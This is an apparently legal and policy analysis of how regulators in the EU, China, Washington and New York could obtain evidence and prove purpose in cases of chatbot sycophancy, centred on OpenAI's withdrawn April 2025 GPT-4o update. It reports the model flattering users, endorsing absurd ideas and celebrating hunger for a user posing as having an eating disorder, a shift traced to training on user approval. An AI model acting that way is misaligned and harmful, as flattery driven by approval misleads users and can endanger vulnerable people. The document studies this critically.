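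To prove that a company knew its model flattered users, a regulator needs launch reviews and internal messages. A launch review may record what the company tested, who objected and why managers overruled them. If an engineer warned before the release that the model was flattering people, the company knew when it released the model. If she sent the same warning after users began to complain, the company may only have found out then. Missing evidence is harder to interpret, since a company without a test for flattery may never have thought of one or may have preferred not to know.

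### Powers to obtain the evidence

The EU's AI Office has extensive powers over chatbots whose provider also developed the underlying model. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the summer's amendments clarified its powers to request information and to inspect companies remotely or on site. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 75a*, the AI Office can order a company to give it access to an AI system and explain how the system works. It can also appoint outside auditors and require the company to keep relevant data, which could include an old model version if the company hasn't already deleted it. EU market surveillance law lets inspectors obtain products under a cover identity, which suits a blind audit.

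The AI Office may enter business premises only in the EU, so it would have to ask a company headquartered in San Francisco for internal messages held there. If it makes the request by formal decision, the company faces a fine for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The AI Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, so consumer authorities could not simply use the same evidence in their own cases.

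The Act's documentation duties may be even more useful than an inspection. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they trained a model, the reasons for their main design choices and what they designed it to optimise for. The AI Office can ask to see this documentation, and a statement in it that the developer optimised a model for approval or retention would be direct evidence of purpose. Developers have until August 2027 to document models they released before August 2025.

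Chinese authorities automatically receive safety assessments of companion services, but the required topics do not include excessive catering to users. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) adds that companies must retain network logs as the law requires. If a company fails to carry out an assessment, the authorities can order one and inspect the company on site. If a service poses significant safety risks, they can summon its legal representative or principal officer for an interview. But companies must let users delete their chat histories, so some of the best evidence of dependence may disappear.

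Washington's attorney general can issue a civil investigative demand, which compels a company to produce documents, answer written questions or give testimony before anyone files a lawsuit. The state's Consumer Protection Act grants this power and also covers breaches of the chatbot law.

New York's chatbot law grants no subpoena power, but the attorney general can issue subpoenas under a general state law on repeated fraud or illegality. Her June 2026 subpoena to OpenAI shows how much such a demand can cover. Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices* reports that it seeks material on how the company keeps users engaged, its policies on minors and older adults, and the model's tendency to flatter or agree. ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users* also lists user retention and the internal policies that govern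 OpenAI's models. Miller's (2026) *US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure* reports that OpenAI confirmed the states were demanding internal documents.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of its sycophantic update to GPT-4o within a week of withdrawing it. It had released the update over two days, starting on Thursday 24 April 2025. By Sunday, the company knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the withdrawn model's replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

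OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of feedback and memory, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable replies, so the new signal probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

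OpenAI's automated test results had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but their hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy. None of the pre-release evaluations specifically tested for it either, although OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discouraged it. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

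Seven months later, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) added details that would matter to a regulator. The *New York Times* investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had considered several versions for release, and staff called the one it chose HH. According to four employees, users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the company considered the rate at which users returned an important measure of success.

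The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH too readily kept conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account, in which testers had only a vague sense that something was off. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. An investigator should first ask for the messages and their dates, which would show who knew what before the launch.

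The version OpenAI restored, known as GG, dated from late March. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

Florida's complaint also quotes the company's public description of the model's replies as evidence against the company, PPC Land reports. Other companies may conclude that they should publish less after a failure, which is another reason to require documentation by law.

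### Whether a known side effect counts as a purpose

Claimants have accused OpenAI of several different states of mind. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), on behalf of Allan Brooks, alleges that OpenAI and Altman designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic" and knew that it would cause some users to suffer depression and psychosis. The Florida Attorney General accuses Altman of "reckless and willful conduct" and alleges that he personally chose which features went into production. Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026) quotes "Willful, Dangerous, Reckless, and Unlawful Conduct" in its headline about the eight states' suits. A regulator would have to separate four ideas:

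- Intent means that the company wants the flattery, either for its own sake or as a way of keeping users. A message saying "the praise brings them back, so leave it in" would prove it.
- Knowledge means that the company is practically certain that a version flatters people but releases it for another reason, such as its skill at coding.
- Recklessness means that the company is aware of a serious risk of flattery and takes it without a good reason.
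- Objective design means that the company has built or trained the product in such a way that flattery serves a particular end, whatever anyone there believes.

The published accounts of the GPT-4o update don't show that anyone at OpenAI wanted the model to flatter users. Recklessness is easier to argue, because staff had raised a concern and managers released the model without a test that could resolve it. A regulator might also be able to prove knowledge, depending on how specific the Slack messages were.

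American courts don't always treat knowledge of an effect as purpose. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a sex discrimination case, the Supreme Court held that purpose requires acting "because of" an effect, not merely "in spite of" it. By that standard, a company that releases a model for its coding skills, knowing that it also flatters users, doesn't have the purpose of flattering them. Under the stricter law on intentional injuries, people intend a result if they know it is substantially certain to follow. The closest precedent for Washington's wording may be *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), which concerned items "designed" for use with illegal drugs. The Court took "designed" to refer to a product's objective features. A Washington court could adopt any of these approaches when it interprets the phrase "designed to" in deciding whether praise is designed to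 prolong use.

Calling flattery a side effect may concede too much to the company. A bakery knows that some customers will gain weight, but this is a side effect because the weight gain doesn't help sell cakes. Flattery, however, was a means of getting users' approval in training, even if nobody chose it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked.

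That is still not quite enough in Washington, because approval is not the same as attachment or longer use. The A/B test could connect approval to longer use. If managers released HH because people returned to it more often, and knew that praise was part of the reason, they kept the praise because it prolonged use. That is a purpose even under the strict test in *Feeney*. If they thought people were returning for better answers, they wanted to prolong use but not through praise, and they would be liable only under an objective test. That test would be easier to meet if the company had trained the model directly on retention.

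Companies can argue that an objective test would put any popular chatbot under suspicion, because every business wants its customers to come back, although the word "excessive" limits this danger in Washington. A test based on what the company knew would instead reward companies that avoid finding out whether their chatbots flatter users. Anthropic developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, so OpenAI could have had one by 2025. The later warning letter from the state attorneys general only partly solves this problem, because a company can know that chatbots sometimes flatter people without knowing that its latest version does.

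The EU's new ban on AI systems that create intimate images without consent offers a better model for unintended outputs. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the ban can apply to a system not intended to create such images if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Legislators could adapt this test to flattery, and a company would gain nothing by refusing to test for it. A blind audit would show whether the flattery was reproducible, and since April 2025 no large developer can plausibly call it unforeseeable.

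### The update under the four rules

Only the EU ban was in force when OpenAI released the update in April 2025, and the Act's rules on fines did not apply until that August. But suppose all four rules had applied in full at the time.

In the EU, the replies could plausibly count as a deceptive technique, since OpenAI called them disingenuous. They would probably also meet the "purposefully" requirement, because the Commission's reading allows the objective to belong to the system "within the implicit objectives it may pursue". OpenAI could answer that the flattery was incidental. That defence would be weaker because OpenAI didn't test for sycophancy before release, but the company would point out that it quickly withdrew the update.

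The effect on users and the harm would be much harder to prove. When a user mockingly proposed a cafe that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential", but a regulator would have to show that someone was likely to invest in one. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a more serious exchange, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT celebrated the feeling of hunger. Such a reply could have caused a real patient significant harm. Since 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, a regulator could argue that some of them were likely to suffer such harm. It would still have to show that a few days of flattery were likely to change what such a person did.

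A case covering the months around the update would be stronger. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. But they don't attribute these cases specifically to the April version, and the authority would have to prove what part flattery played in each.

The Chinese measures would probably not apply to ChatGPT. Latham & Watkins thinks they are unlikely to extend to providers based abroad, and the measures exclude general assistants that offer no continuing emotional interaction. If a Chinese companion app released a similar update, a regulator could use its logs to prove excessive catering. A few days would rarely be long enough to make users dependent and damage their relationships, though the update might worsen an existing attachment. A target for how many users return each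 day could support a case under Article 10, which forbids making dependence a goal of the service, but people can use something every day without depending on it.

In Washington, the attorney general would begin with accounts that OpenAI knew belonged to minors. The law probably covers ChatGPT, because its memory helps it sustain a relationship across conversations. The praise was excessive by almost any standard, and the attorney general would not have to prove that it had an effect or caused harm. OpenAI would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable measures before the launch, though it responded quickly afterwards. The outcome would therefore depend mainly on OpenAI's purpose, and on whether the people who approved HH had connected its praise with the higher return rate.

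New York's attorney general would have the easiest case. OpenAI has described the update as "overly flattering or agreeable", and the model behaved this way generally, not just in a single reply. She would need no evidence of purpose, effect or harm. Age would be a small obstacle, because in late 2025 OpenAI was still planning to introduce age verification, so in April it presumably had not checked most users' ages by a method that New York would accept. Any New Yorker the chatbot flattered without such a check, adult or minor, could support a claim. Withdrawing HH might not have ended the violation, because Altman said the version that replaced it was also too sycophantic.
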